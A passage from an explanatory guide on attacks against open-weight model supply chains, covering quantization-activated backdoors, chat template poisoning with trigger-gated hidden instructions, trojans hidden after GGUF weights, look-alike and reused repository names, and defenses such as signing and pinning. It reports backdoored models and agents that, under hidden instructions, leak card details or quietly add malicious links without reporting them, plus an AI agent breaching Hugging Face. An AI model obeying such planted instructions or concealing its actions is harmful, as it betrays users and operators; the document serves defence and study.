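| StarCoder 3B (2024) | Code without detected security flaws | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Phi-2 (2024) | Code without detected security flaws | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 2B (2024) | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
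| Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B (2025) | Successful attempts to bypass safety training | 6.0% | 8.0% | 93.7% |

The 2025 rows are for 4-bit GGUF copies. In the coding tests shown here, the attacked model wrote more secure code at full precision than the original, so a developer comparing published scores would have reason to prefer the attacked model.

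An attacker who doesn't know which GGUF type people will use can target nine at once. The Llama model attacked this way wrote code without detected flaws 100% of the time at full precision and between 11% and 44% of the time after quantization. Copies made with two other quantization methods, HQQ and GPTQ, also wrote insecure code much more often than the full-precision model, but they hardly ever inserted the advertisement.

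In this attack, the person who makes the GGUF copy is honest and converts the file correctly. If the insurer repeated the conversion, the two copies would match. The harmful file would carry the name of the person who converted it, although the attacker published the original.

*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) keeps the earlier attack's two stages, adding the bad behavior and then removing it at full precision, but uses a different training objective for both. It targets simpler quantization methods that users run on their own machines.

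### Defending against quantization attacks

The most direct defense is to test the copy that will run in production, at the precision it will use, because scores for the full-precision original don't reliably predict how its quantized copies will behave. The quantized models in these experiments misbehaved without a trigger, so tests of code security or refusals would have exposed them. If an attacker trained the quantized copy to misbehave only on a trigger, ordinary tests would probably miss it.

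A second defense is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them, which pushes some weights out of the ranges the attack depends on. In the 2024 study, Egashira and colleagues tested several noise levels on an attacked copy of Phi-2 that wrote secure code 18.5% of the time. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised this to 97.5% without reducing the copy's programming ability. Ten times as much noise cut the share of programming problems it solved from 44% to 14%, while a tenth as much left the attack mostly effective.

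The right amount of noise differs between models. In the 2025 study, Egashira and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B needed only 0.0001, and that 0.001 noticeably reduced its abilities. They found these levels by trial and error on models they knew to be malicious. A user with an unfamiliar model would have to choose the amount without knowing whether the model contained an attack.

### Hijacking a conversion service

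Converting a model to a different file format should not change its behavior, but attackers can target the program that does the conversion. Hugging Face ran a public service that converted pickle-based PyTorch models to safetensors, a format that cannot carry code. In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could take over this service with a malicious model.

HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that anyone could give the conversion service the name of a public repository, including someone else's. The service downloaded the PyTorch file, opened it and saved the weights as safetensors. An official Hugging Face bot then sent the new file to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

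Opening the PyTorch file ran any code in it. HiddenLayer submitted a model containing harmless test code, which ran on the service's machine and contacted HiddenLayer's own server. The bot's access token was available to programs on the same machine, so an attacker could have stolen it and sent pull requests in the bot's name to any repository on the site.

HiddenLayer did not take the token. To test whether an attacker could stay on the machine, it built a similar service in its own account and replaced one of its functions. The replacement was still there after a page refresh. On the real service, an attacker could have used this to alter every model other people submitted afterwards, for example by adding a backdoor to the weights. The attacker could also have stolen the tokens of users who converted private models.

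Repository owners had good reason to trust the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions. Google had accepted the bot's pull request for an image model with 3.8 million downloads a month. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering with that model, but said that someone might already have compromised the service unnoticed.

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing, to give it time to shut down the service or add safeguards. HiddenLayer's post does not mention a fix. A converter using PyTorch's restricted loader, which has since become the default, would have rejected HiddenLayer's model.

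Owners can also check a conversion they accepted in the past by comparing the weights in the old and new files. Every weight should match exactly, because safetensors conversion changes only how the file stores the numbers, while quantization changes the numbers themselves. Owners should make the comparison on an isolated machine, because this requires opening the original pickle file again.

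## Chat templates that add hidden instructions

Whoever makes a GGUF copy of a model also chooses the chat template in the file. A dishonest person can edit the template to add instructions to the conversation, and so control some of the model's replies without changing any weights. Researchers call this chat template poisoning.

### How a template can insert words

Suppose the insurer gives its claims model one standing instruction, "Sort each letter by type of claim," and a customer writes, "A stone cracked my windshield." The model can only receive one continuous text, so the template combines the two messages. It writes a marker that opens the operator's turn, then the insurer's instruction and a closing marker. It does the same with the customer's letter, using a marker that opens the user's turn. Finally, it adds a marker that opens the model's turn, and the model replies by continuing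 the text from there.

The markers have to match the ones in the model's training data, so templates differ between models. In examples from the software project NobodyWho, Gemma 4's format labels the model's turns "model", while LFM2's labels them "assistant".

Publishers write most templates in Jinja2, a small programming language with loops and conditions. Legitimate templates need conditions, for instance to list tools only when the model has some, and an attacker can add another. A harmless version of this attack might check whether the latest letter contains the word "windshield" and, if so, insert "Mention that the office closes at noon on Fridays" before the insurer's instruction. The chat window would still show only the original messages, so the insurer's staff would not know why the reply to the customer mentioned Friday's hours.

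Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe the altered template T′ with a simple rule:

T′(m) = p + T(m) if the latest user message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

Here m is the conversation, T is the original template, and p is the attacker's instruction. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would with the original template, so its ordinary replies don't get worse. Backdoors trained into the weights usually change ordinary replies at least slightly.

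The attack needs no software flaw because developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, and the inserted words appear at the top of the operator's part of the text. Some earlier template attacks, including ARTEX's and one reported in 2024, tried to run commands on the computer. A restricted template environment stops those attacks but not this one, because templates must be able to add text to do their job.

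### Pillar Security's demonstration

Fogel demonstrated the attack for the security firm Pillar Security in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (July 2025), using an altered template for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. When a user asked for a web page, the model included a malicious script in the code, but it answered general questions and requests for jokes normally. Phi-4-mini needs a custom template to call other software, so an unusual template in its file would not look suspicious.

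Fogel also found that a repository's page on Hugging Face displayed the template from only the first GGUF file. Repositories often hold the same model at several levels of precision, each in its own file with its own template. The other files could therefore contain hidden instructions even if the template on the page was clean.

Pillar Security reported this to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025. A week later Hugging Face replied that the issue was how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it would not change the design immediately. LM Studio, whose program runs models on personal computers, answered that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

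A demonstration on one model could not show whether other models would follow a hidden instruction. Later that year, Fogel met Omer Hofman, a researcher at Fujitsu, at a security conference. Pillar Security says their two teams worked together to find out.

### Tests on 18 models

Fogel and Hofman's teams tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with a clean template and a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger phrase. These four combinations show whether a change in the replies comes from the template, the trigger phrase alone or the two together. The triggers were polite phrases that people might add to a question anyway, such as a request for precision.

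In the first experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Each model answered 500 questions in each condition. In the second experiment, the instruction was to include a web address the attacker had chosen.

| Model | Correct answers, clean template | Correct answers, poisoned template and trigger | Replies with the attacker's address, poisoned template and trigger |
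|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 71.8% | 19.2% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96.0% | 7.2% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 97.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 90.4% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.0% | 67.6% | 100% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% | 91% |

With only the trigger or only the poisoned template, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points, and no model produced the attacker's address. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. One was that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

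The reader could see the address in the table. On average, the attack succeeded 81% of the time when the model had to hide the address in a comment in the reply's code, and 67% of the time when it had to encode the address.

Larger models in the Llama family followed the hidden instructions more reliably, probably because they are better at following instructions in general. Fogel and colleagues found such a correlation but did not establish its cause. Compliance also depended on the instruction, since the small Qwen3 model always included the address but still answered most questions correctly. None of the models was close in size to today's leading ones, so the results don't show how those would respond.

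The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models with four inference engines, the programs that run a model: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang stayed within five percentage points of llama.cpp's on average. This is unsurprising because every engine ran the template before the model received any input. Switching engines helps only if the new one ignores the template in the file and uses its own. Fogel notes that some engines can do this for simpler models.

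*BadTemplate* (2026) uses the same method against chat models that classify text. Its template puts the backdoor instruction in the system prompt and, like Pillar Security's, requires no training.

### Tool calls

A hidden instruction can do more damage when the model controls other software. Fogel and colleagues tested three models in 3,868 runs on two sets of agent tasks. In AgentDojo, agents handle email, travel bookings and bank payments. In Agent Security Bench, the attacker tries to get the agent to use a malicious tool.

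| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, clean template | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 8 billion | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |

The figures are attack success rates. On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger was never above 0.8%. The Agent Security Bench results are less clear because GPT-OSS often chose the malicious tool even with a clean template.

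Qwen3's low rates are a weak reason to trust it, because it rarely refused. In 46% of its failed AgentDojo runs, its reasoning addressed only the user's task, not the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it reached its length limit before it finished reasoning.

Both sets of tasks come with defenses against malicious instructions in emails, web pages and tool results. Most of these defenses mark such material as untrusted, which had little effect here because the hidden instruction was in the operator's part of the text. One defense cut Mistral's rate from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

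Fogel and colleagues also attacked two widely used agent programs. A shopping agent sent made-up card details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger, then completed the purchase as usual. A coding agent built on the OpenHands platform added a link to an outside script to a web application in all five of its trials, and did not mention the link when it described its work. In eight trials without the trigger, neither agent did anything wrong. The trials were few, but they show the attack working from the download to the theft.

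### Unread space at the end of a GGUF file

A poisoned template only affects what the model writes, but an attacker can also deliver a program in the same GGUF file because of how loaders read the format.

A GGUF file consists of a header, metadata, a table of tensors (blocks of weights) and a data section that holds the weights themselves, in that order. According to amaljithkuttamath's *What's Actually Inside a GGUF File?*, the table lists each tensor's name, dimensions, quantization type and offset from the start of the data section.

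The loader uses the offsets to find each block, so the model's data ends at

end of model = start of data section + largest value of (offset + size)

Suppose the data section starts at byte 6,000,000, and the last block has an offset of 4,990,000,000 and a size of 10,000,000. The model then ends at byte 5,006,000,000. If the file is 5,017,470,000 bytes long, the last 11.47 million bytes belong to no block. The loader does not need to read them, so the model works normally and the user gets no warning. Düzgün points out that the safetensors loader would reject such a file, because it requires the listed blocks to fill the file exactly.

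Bytes after the last block can't start by themselves. Something else has to extract the program and run it.

### Five malicious models in November 2026

Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, published by the security project Malspark, found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The scan covered 226,310 repositories with GGUF files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*), so about one in 45,000 was malicious.

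Two other large searches found no real attacks. The software company Splunk checked about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026 and found no malicious templates, according to Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*. A check using *c4nary*, a free tool for inspecting GGUF files, covered 192,032 repositories and found four templates with hidden instructions activated by a trigger, all apparently made for testing or research.

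Mir2k, the first account in Düzgün's scan, was new. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the account created 14 repositories on November 22. Twelve were empty and named after models people were expecting. The other two offered "uncensored" models, which refuse fewer requests. Each had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the weights. In one of the files, the program was compressed so that it contained no recognizable signature.

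The templates were clean at first. On November 26 the account replaced both templates twice within about nine hours. The new templates added a message in French instructing the model to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, a command language for Windows. Copying that line into PowerShell would extract the program from the model file and start it, but just loading the model or chatting with it would not.

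The program, called ollie, is a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the computer from elsewhere. It can steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam, and it mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. Antivirus programs did not flag the files in Düzgün's tests.

Anyone who reviewed the template before November 26 would have found nothing wrong, although the trojan was already in the file. People who downloaded the models before then have the trojan but not the instruction that starts it, unless they downloaded the file again after the change.

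The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, advertised for cybersecurity work. The trigger was a two-word phrase that begins many ordinary questions. The template then inserted a fake system instruction that directed any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack didn't require anyone to copy a command, but it worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run the script. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

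### Downloads and the takedown

Düzgün says that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, though the article's headline presents the downloads as "2400+ victims". The number of users could also exceed the number of downloads, because a company can download a file once and share it with hundreds of employees. Of the 2,428 downloads, 1,946 were of Mir2k's models, where infection required a Windows user to run the line. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report on the case, says that nobody knows how many computers were infected.

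Most of what is known about the files comes from Düzgün, who also wrote the scanner that found them. KIberblick independently confirmed one part by finding a copy of timdedid's model that was still available in Ollama's public library on November 29. The copy had 173 downloads, and its hash matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's report.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy. Downloads had continued until then, and Faisal reports a total of 2,807 as of November 28. The takedown did not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

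### Checking the template

A template is readable text, so a reviewer can find a backdoor in it far more easily than one in the weights. A backdoor adds fewer than ten lines, though, and a person may miss them in a template that can run to hundreds. Software that compares the template in the GGUF file with the original publisher's will show every added line. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this.

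A difference between templates doesn't prove an attack, because converters adapt templates to particular programs and companies add their own safety instructions. Hodgkinson found mismatches between the templates that repositories displayed and those inside the files, and all had innocent explanations. The insurer can read the changed lines in the few models it uses, but a hub would have too many to check by hand. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in Hugging Face's GGUF files in April 2026.

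They suggest that hubs scan templates for suspicious combinations, such as code that checks the user's message for particular words and then adds an instruction. When the team uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face as a test, its scanners looked for malware, unsafe pickle files and similar threats, but not for these combinations, and raised no warning. Even a scanner built for templates, such as *c4nary*, can miss an instruction that avoids the wording it looks for.

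The insurer could also ignore the template in the GGUF file and load the model with a separate template that someone has reviewed, as ThreatRoundup recommends. The file's template then has no effect, even if it is poisoned or the publisher changes it later.

### Rebuilding the file and restricting agents

Replacing the template would not remove a program hidden after the weights in the model file. Düzgün's tool gguf-radar checks for both problems without running anything, and can build a new file with the same weights and none of the extra bytes. A backdoor in the weights would remain in the new file. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which was two days old, and advised readers to inspect its code and run it on an isolated machine.

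KIberblick also advises teams to record the exact version and hash of each file they approve, and to check every new version. Pinning an early Mir2k file would have blocked the poisoned template but kept the trojan, so both checks are necessary before approval.

Limiting an agent's permissions can help even when nobody has noticed the poisoned template. An agent without access to a command line could not have run timdedid's script. If an agent needs a command line, ThreatRoundup recommends running it in a disposable virtual machine with none of the user's real accounts on it. People who chat with a model directly can protect themselves by never running a command from it that they don't understand.

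These limits are less effective against an attack that looks like the agent's normal work. The OpenHands agent added the malicious link while editing a web page, which was its job. A rule against downloading scripts would not have stopped it, so someone would have had to review the code before publishing the page to catch the link.

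## How compromised models reach their users

An attacker who has built a harmful model still has to get someone to load it. Few people would knowingly choose a stranger's file over one from Alibaba or OpenAI, so attackers often exploit a trusted publisher's reputation or fake one of their own.

### Look-alike names

Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's account name and the model's name, separated by a slash. Only one account at a time can have a given account name, but any account can use any model name. An impostor can therefore register an account name that resembles the publisher's, as Mithril Security did with "EleuterAI", or copy only the model's name and rely on users not checking the account.

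An attacker copied a model's name in this way in autumn 2026. The firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, published through seven accounts, that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. People downloaded them more than 32,000 times, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on Pluto Security's analysis. One repository, "qwen2-tiny", had 28,412 of those downloads by October 28.

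That repository contained no model. Its code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The code disguised this program as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker a command line on the server. The intended victims were people who use the programs Xinference and GPUStack to run models on servers with graphics cards. The code ran as soon as an operator loaded the repository with `trust_remote_code` turned on, so the attack did not exploit a flaw in the software.

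According to Antipov, Hugging Face's automated scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect that the Python code was harmful.

Pluto Security discovered the first wave of repositories because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container (an isolated environment for running software) and take over the server running it. By the end of October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but a copy under another account was still available.

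The downloads don't show how many servers the attacker infected. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, which suggests that far fewer than 32,000 servers ran the miner for long. Pluto Security did see nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. Deleting the miner may leave the attacker's other access in place, so anyone who loaded one of these models should also replace the passwords and keys on the server.

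### Inflated popularity

In May 2026, a fake model reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. HiddenLayer's original report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), describes how the account Open-OSS imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The account copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script from it.

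The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this led through several more steps to a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login cookies, and took screenshots. On Linux and Mac computers, the command failed without an error message.

A stolen login cookie can let a thief into an account without the password or a second authentication step. HiddenLayer therefore advised victims to wipe the computer before logging in to anything on it, and to treat every open browser session as compromised. Keeping `trust_remote_code` off would not have protected them, because they ran the script themselves.

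In under 18 hours, the repository had 667 likes and about 244,000 downloads, more than twice the recent download total that Hugging Face showed in October for DeepSeek's own release of V4.1 Flash. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated. The likes are the stronger evidence, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer has no similar breakdown of the downloads, so nobody outside Hugging Face can say how many came from real people.

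Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a second publisher, which had uploaded six repositories on April 24. These had names such as "DeepSeek-V4-Pro" and contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

Attackers can fake popularity on a large scale. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers advertised fake game cheats through 3,501 Spaces (small web applications hosted on Hugging Face) and 1,559 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. One installer contained a program that steals passwords and other data. Antipov (2026), in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд*, adds that the deception included hundreds of thousands of stars, GitHub's version of likes. The lures weren't models,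 but people who choose models rely on similar popularity counts.

The insurer should therefore ignore popularity when deciding whether a repository is genuine. Following a link from the publisher's own website is safer, because an impostor can make a fake page that exactly copies the real one.

### Deleted names that someone else registers

Checking the publisher's name only when choosing a model may not be enough, because the name can later belong to somebody else. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed this in 2025 and calls it model namespace reuse.

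Suppose the insurer's code loads a model called `HarborAI/claims-sorter`. Each time the code requests the model, Hugging Face looks up claims-sorter under the account HarborAI and sends whatever files it finds there. The request doesn't identify who owned the account when the developer wrote the code. If HarborAI deletes its account, Hugging Face makes the name available again, and a stranger can register it and upload a different model as claims-sorter. The insurer's unchanged code will then download the stranger's files.

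After a simple deletion, the insurer may get a warning, because every request fails with a "not found" error until someone takes over the name. A developer who investigates the error will learn that the publisher has gone, but one who doesn't may be relieved when the code starts working again.

A company takeover is more dangerous. If a larger firm buys HarborAI and moves the models to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so the insurer's code keeps working. The firm might then delete the old HarborAI account as unnecessary. If a stranger registers that account name and uploads a model called claims-sorter, the redirect stops and the insurer gets the stranger's model. According to SC Media, the switch may attract less suspicion because there is no downtime.

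Unit 42 tested this against two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models to their customers. Google's Vertex AI put a green check on models that Google had verified could run on the service. Some of those models came from accounts that no longer existed. Unit 42 registered one of the account names, uploaded a model with the same name as the original and code that connected to Unit 42's server, and deployed it through Vertex AI. This gave Unit 42 access to the environment that ran the model, a dedicated container with limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud.

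The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where Unit 42 gained the permissions of the machine running the model. An attacker could have used that access as a foothold in a customer's Azure environment. Unit 42 removed the harmful code from both models after the tests.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which stops customers from deploying them. Unit 42 also reported the problem to Microsoft and Hugging Face, but does not describe any changes by either company.

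Google's scan protects people who deploy models through Vertex AI, but many others download them directly from Hugging Face. Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects, including some well-known ones, that referred to models under names anyone could register. It also found such models on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists. These projects and models were exposed to the technique, but Unit 42 doesn't report any criminal use of it.

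An attacker can also replace a software package with a malicious one of the same name. In December 2022, the nightly builds of PyTorch, which are test versions released every day, required a package called torchtriton. PyTorch kept this package on its own server, but someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, and the installer downloaded that one instead.

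PyTorch warned everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between December 25 and December 30. The malicious package collected passwords and keys from the computer's settings and files from the user's home directory, then sent them to an outside server. The malicious code ran only when a program imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable releases were unaffected. PyTorch renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

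### Stolen accounts and malicious updates

An attacker who steals a publisher's access can upload files under the publisher's real name, to the page that users have already checked, without having to imitate anyone.

ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) describes a North Korea-linked campaign against ordinary software that has reached at least 7,609 GitHub repositories belonging to 2,330 accounts. Malware on a developer's computer uses the developer's GitHub access to rewrite their past commits (saved versions of the project), keeping the original author, message and date. Someone reading the project's history therefore sees no sign of a recent change. Hugging Face repositories also use Git, GitHub's version-control system, so someone who stole a model publisher's access could attempt something similar.

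On March 24, 2026, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. The maintainers believed the credentials had leaked through Trivy, a security scanner that they ran while building releases and that the attackers had compromised earlier.

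Both versions searched for cloud keys, passwords and Kubernetes credentials and sent them to the attackers. The second was worse because it ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. LiteLLM often holds keys for several AI services, so a single infected server could expose many accounts.

LiteLLM's maintainers said that the compromised versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, but other published estimates run to nearly three hours. Even 40 minutes was long enough to do damage, because many companies' build systems install the latest version automatically. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed that the attack had affected it. The maintainers said that users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image specified exact versions of its packages.

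In these cases, the attacker took over something an honest developer had made. A dishonest publisher can instead upload a component that passes review and change it later, as the account Mir2k did when it replaced its chat templates four days after creating its repositories.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

An attacker inside a model hub's systems could in principle change models from many publishers without stealing any of their passwords. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and gained access to some internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces".

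Hugging Face later reported finding no unauthorized commits and no unauthorized software packages or container images released to users. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that the absence of a malicious package does not prove that the attacker lacked the access to publish one. The findings also come from the company that was attacked, although it is in the best position to examine its own records.

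No model is therefore known to have been altered in this breach. A company that has a model's hash or a copy of the model from before July can check it by downloading the model again and comparing the hashes. Other companies have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

### What pinning a version prevents

Pinning a model means telling the loader to download one exact version instead of the latest. On Hugging Face, a developer does this by setting the loader's `revision` option to a commit's identifier. Git calculates the identifier from the repository's files and history, so changing a file produces a different identifier. PolinRider's rewritten commits therefore have new identifiers, even though they keep their old dates and authors.

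Pinning also protects against name reuse. If a stranger takes over the HarborAI account and uploads a new model, the stranger's repository won't contain the commit the insurer specified, so the download will fail. Even if the stranger copied the original repository with its full history, the insurer would receive the original files.

The table shows what happens if the insurer has pinned its claims model to a commit that its staff reviewed.

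| Event | What the insurer gets |
|---|---|
| A thief uploads a new version from the publisher's account | The version it reviewed |
| The publisher replaces the chat template | The old template |
| A stranger registers the publisher's deleted name | An error, or the original files |
| The reviewed version already contained a backdoor | The backdoor, on every download |
| The repository's code fetches commands from another site | Whatever that site supplies on the day |
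| An attacker poisons the software that loads the model | The right model, loaded by malicious software |

Pinning a model to a specific commit would not have protected people who chose a fake Qwen2 repository, since it was already malicious when they found it. The fake Privacy Filter's script got its instructions from a text-sharing site, so the attacker could change what the script did without modifying the repository. Neither pinning the commit nor comparing hashes would have detected the change. Reviewers therefore need to look for code that downloads anything else, and blocking the model server's access to unapproved sites helps if they miss such code.

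Developers can also pin a model incorrectly. The `revision` option accepts the name of a branch or tag as well as a commit identifier, and the publisher can later point a branch or tag at different files. A model's configuration can also refer to Python code in a second repository, and the developer has to pin that code separately with the `code_revision` option.

Software packages need the same treatment, including the packages that other packages install. Pinning every package to a version from before March 24 would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases. Waiting a few days before installing any new release would also have kept them out, because PyPI blocked the two versions within hours. But both measures also delay security fixes. An insurer that had pinned transformers to an old version would have kept the flaw that let a model's configuration run outside code, so someone has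 to watch for security notices and update the pinned versions.

For important systems, Unit 42 goes further and recommends checking the model, then copying it to storage that the organization controls. The insurer's servers would then load the model without contacting the hub, and would keep working if the publisher deleted it. Unit 42 also advises developers to search their code for every reference to a model, because names can appear in default settings, example notebooks and comments. It found that one popular project's default model had a name that anyone could register. If someone had registered it, users who didn't choose a model themselves would have downloaded whatever the new owner uploaded.

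## Signatures, inventories and tests for backdoors

The insurer needs to know whether its claims model's files are the ones the publisher released, and whether the model behaves as the publisher describes. Cryptography can answer the first question with near certainty, but no method is as reliable for the second, although methods for finding backdoors improved in 2026.

### How a publisher signs a model

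The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one weight among billions produces an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. But an attacker who replaces a model on a web page can also replace the hash listed beside it.

A digital signature ties the hash to a publisher. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can make a valid signature, and anyone can check it with the public key.

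In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, introduced OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a common format for signing a whole model at once. For the claims model, it would work like this:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model, including the tokenizer and chat template.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key, and the publisher uploads the result with the model.
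4. The insurer's software calculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.
5. It checks the signature, and checks that the signer is the publisher the insurer expected.

OpenSSF's tool can sign models of any size and format. Publishers can use their own keys, or they can use Sigstore, a free service, so they don't have to protect a permanent key. They log in to Sigstore through an existing account, and the service links a temporary key to that account and records the signature in a public log.

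The insurer has to know whose signature to look for. In the commands shown in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model supplies the identity of the signer they expect. The "EleuterAI" account that published PoisonGPT could have signed its model with its own key, and the check would have failed only for users who asked for EleutherAI's signature. Google (2023) argues that signing makes such attacks detectable because a tampered model either fails the check or can be traced to whoever signed it.

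Signing also helps when a thief has stolen only the publisher's Hugging Face password, since the thief can upload files but can't sign them. It doesn't help if the thief can also use the publisher's signing account or key.

There is little evidence on how many publishers sign their models. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. Commit signing is an older practice than OMS, so this figure is a poor guide to current use. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that by July 2025 Google and its partners had built OMS into two large hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. That makes signing easier, but doesn't show how many publishers sign their models or how many users check the signatures.

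### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves only who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. The insurer's check will also succeed on a model with a backdoor, whether the publisher planted it or the model learned it from poisoned data.

A backdoored model may also look almost identical to a clean one in use. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed roughly 5,600 parameters of Microsoft's Phi-2, about 0.0002% of the total, in under six minutes. A trigger then made the model write a short marker word. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. Eight prompts are too few to show that the models behave alike in general.

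The original publisher's signature also doesn't cover a converted copy, such as a GGUF version, because the copy has different hashes. Whoever converts the model can sign the copy, which lets the insurer verify who made it but not whether the conversion was faithful. Google therefore recommends adding SLSA, a specification for signed records of how someone built a piece of software.

### Bills of materials for AI

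A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts in a product. Two standard formats for these lists now cover AI. CycloneDX, which the security nonprofit OWASP maintains, added machine learning models in 2023. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added sections for AI models and datasets in 2024.

An entry for the insurer's model could list the base model and its exact version, the adapter, the publisher of each, their hashes and licenses, and the datasets used in training. Both formats can also record how parts relate, for example that one model is a fine-tuned version of another. If researchers later found a backdoor in the adapter, the insurer could search its inventory and find within minutes which of its systems used that adapter. Without an inventory, staff would have to look through code and ask colleagues.

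The inventory is only as accurate and complete as the information its author enters. A publisher can leave out a dataset. Someone could also alter the finished inventory, so it needs its own signature. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, proposes building toward tamper-proof records of this kind. Even a complete, signed inventory describes only what went into the model, so the insurer still has to find out what the model does.

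### Reconstructing a trigger

Since testers are unlikely to meet a trigger by chance, some methods try to work backward from the model to the trigger. Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known one, Neural Cleanse, in 2019 for models that sort images into classes. It takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model put every image in that class:

minimize over m and Δ: Σₓ ℓ(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

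Here x is a clean image, f is the model and y is the class under test. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the pattern Δ replaces the image there. The loss ℓ is low when the model outputs y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The constant λ sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the patch small.

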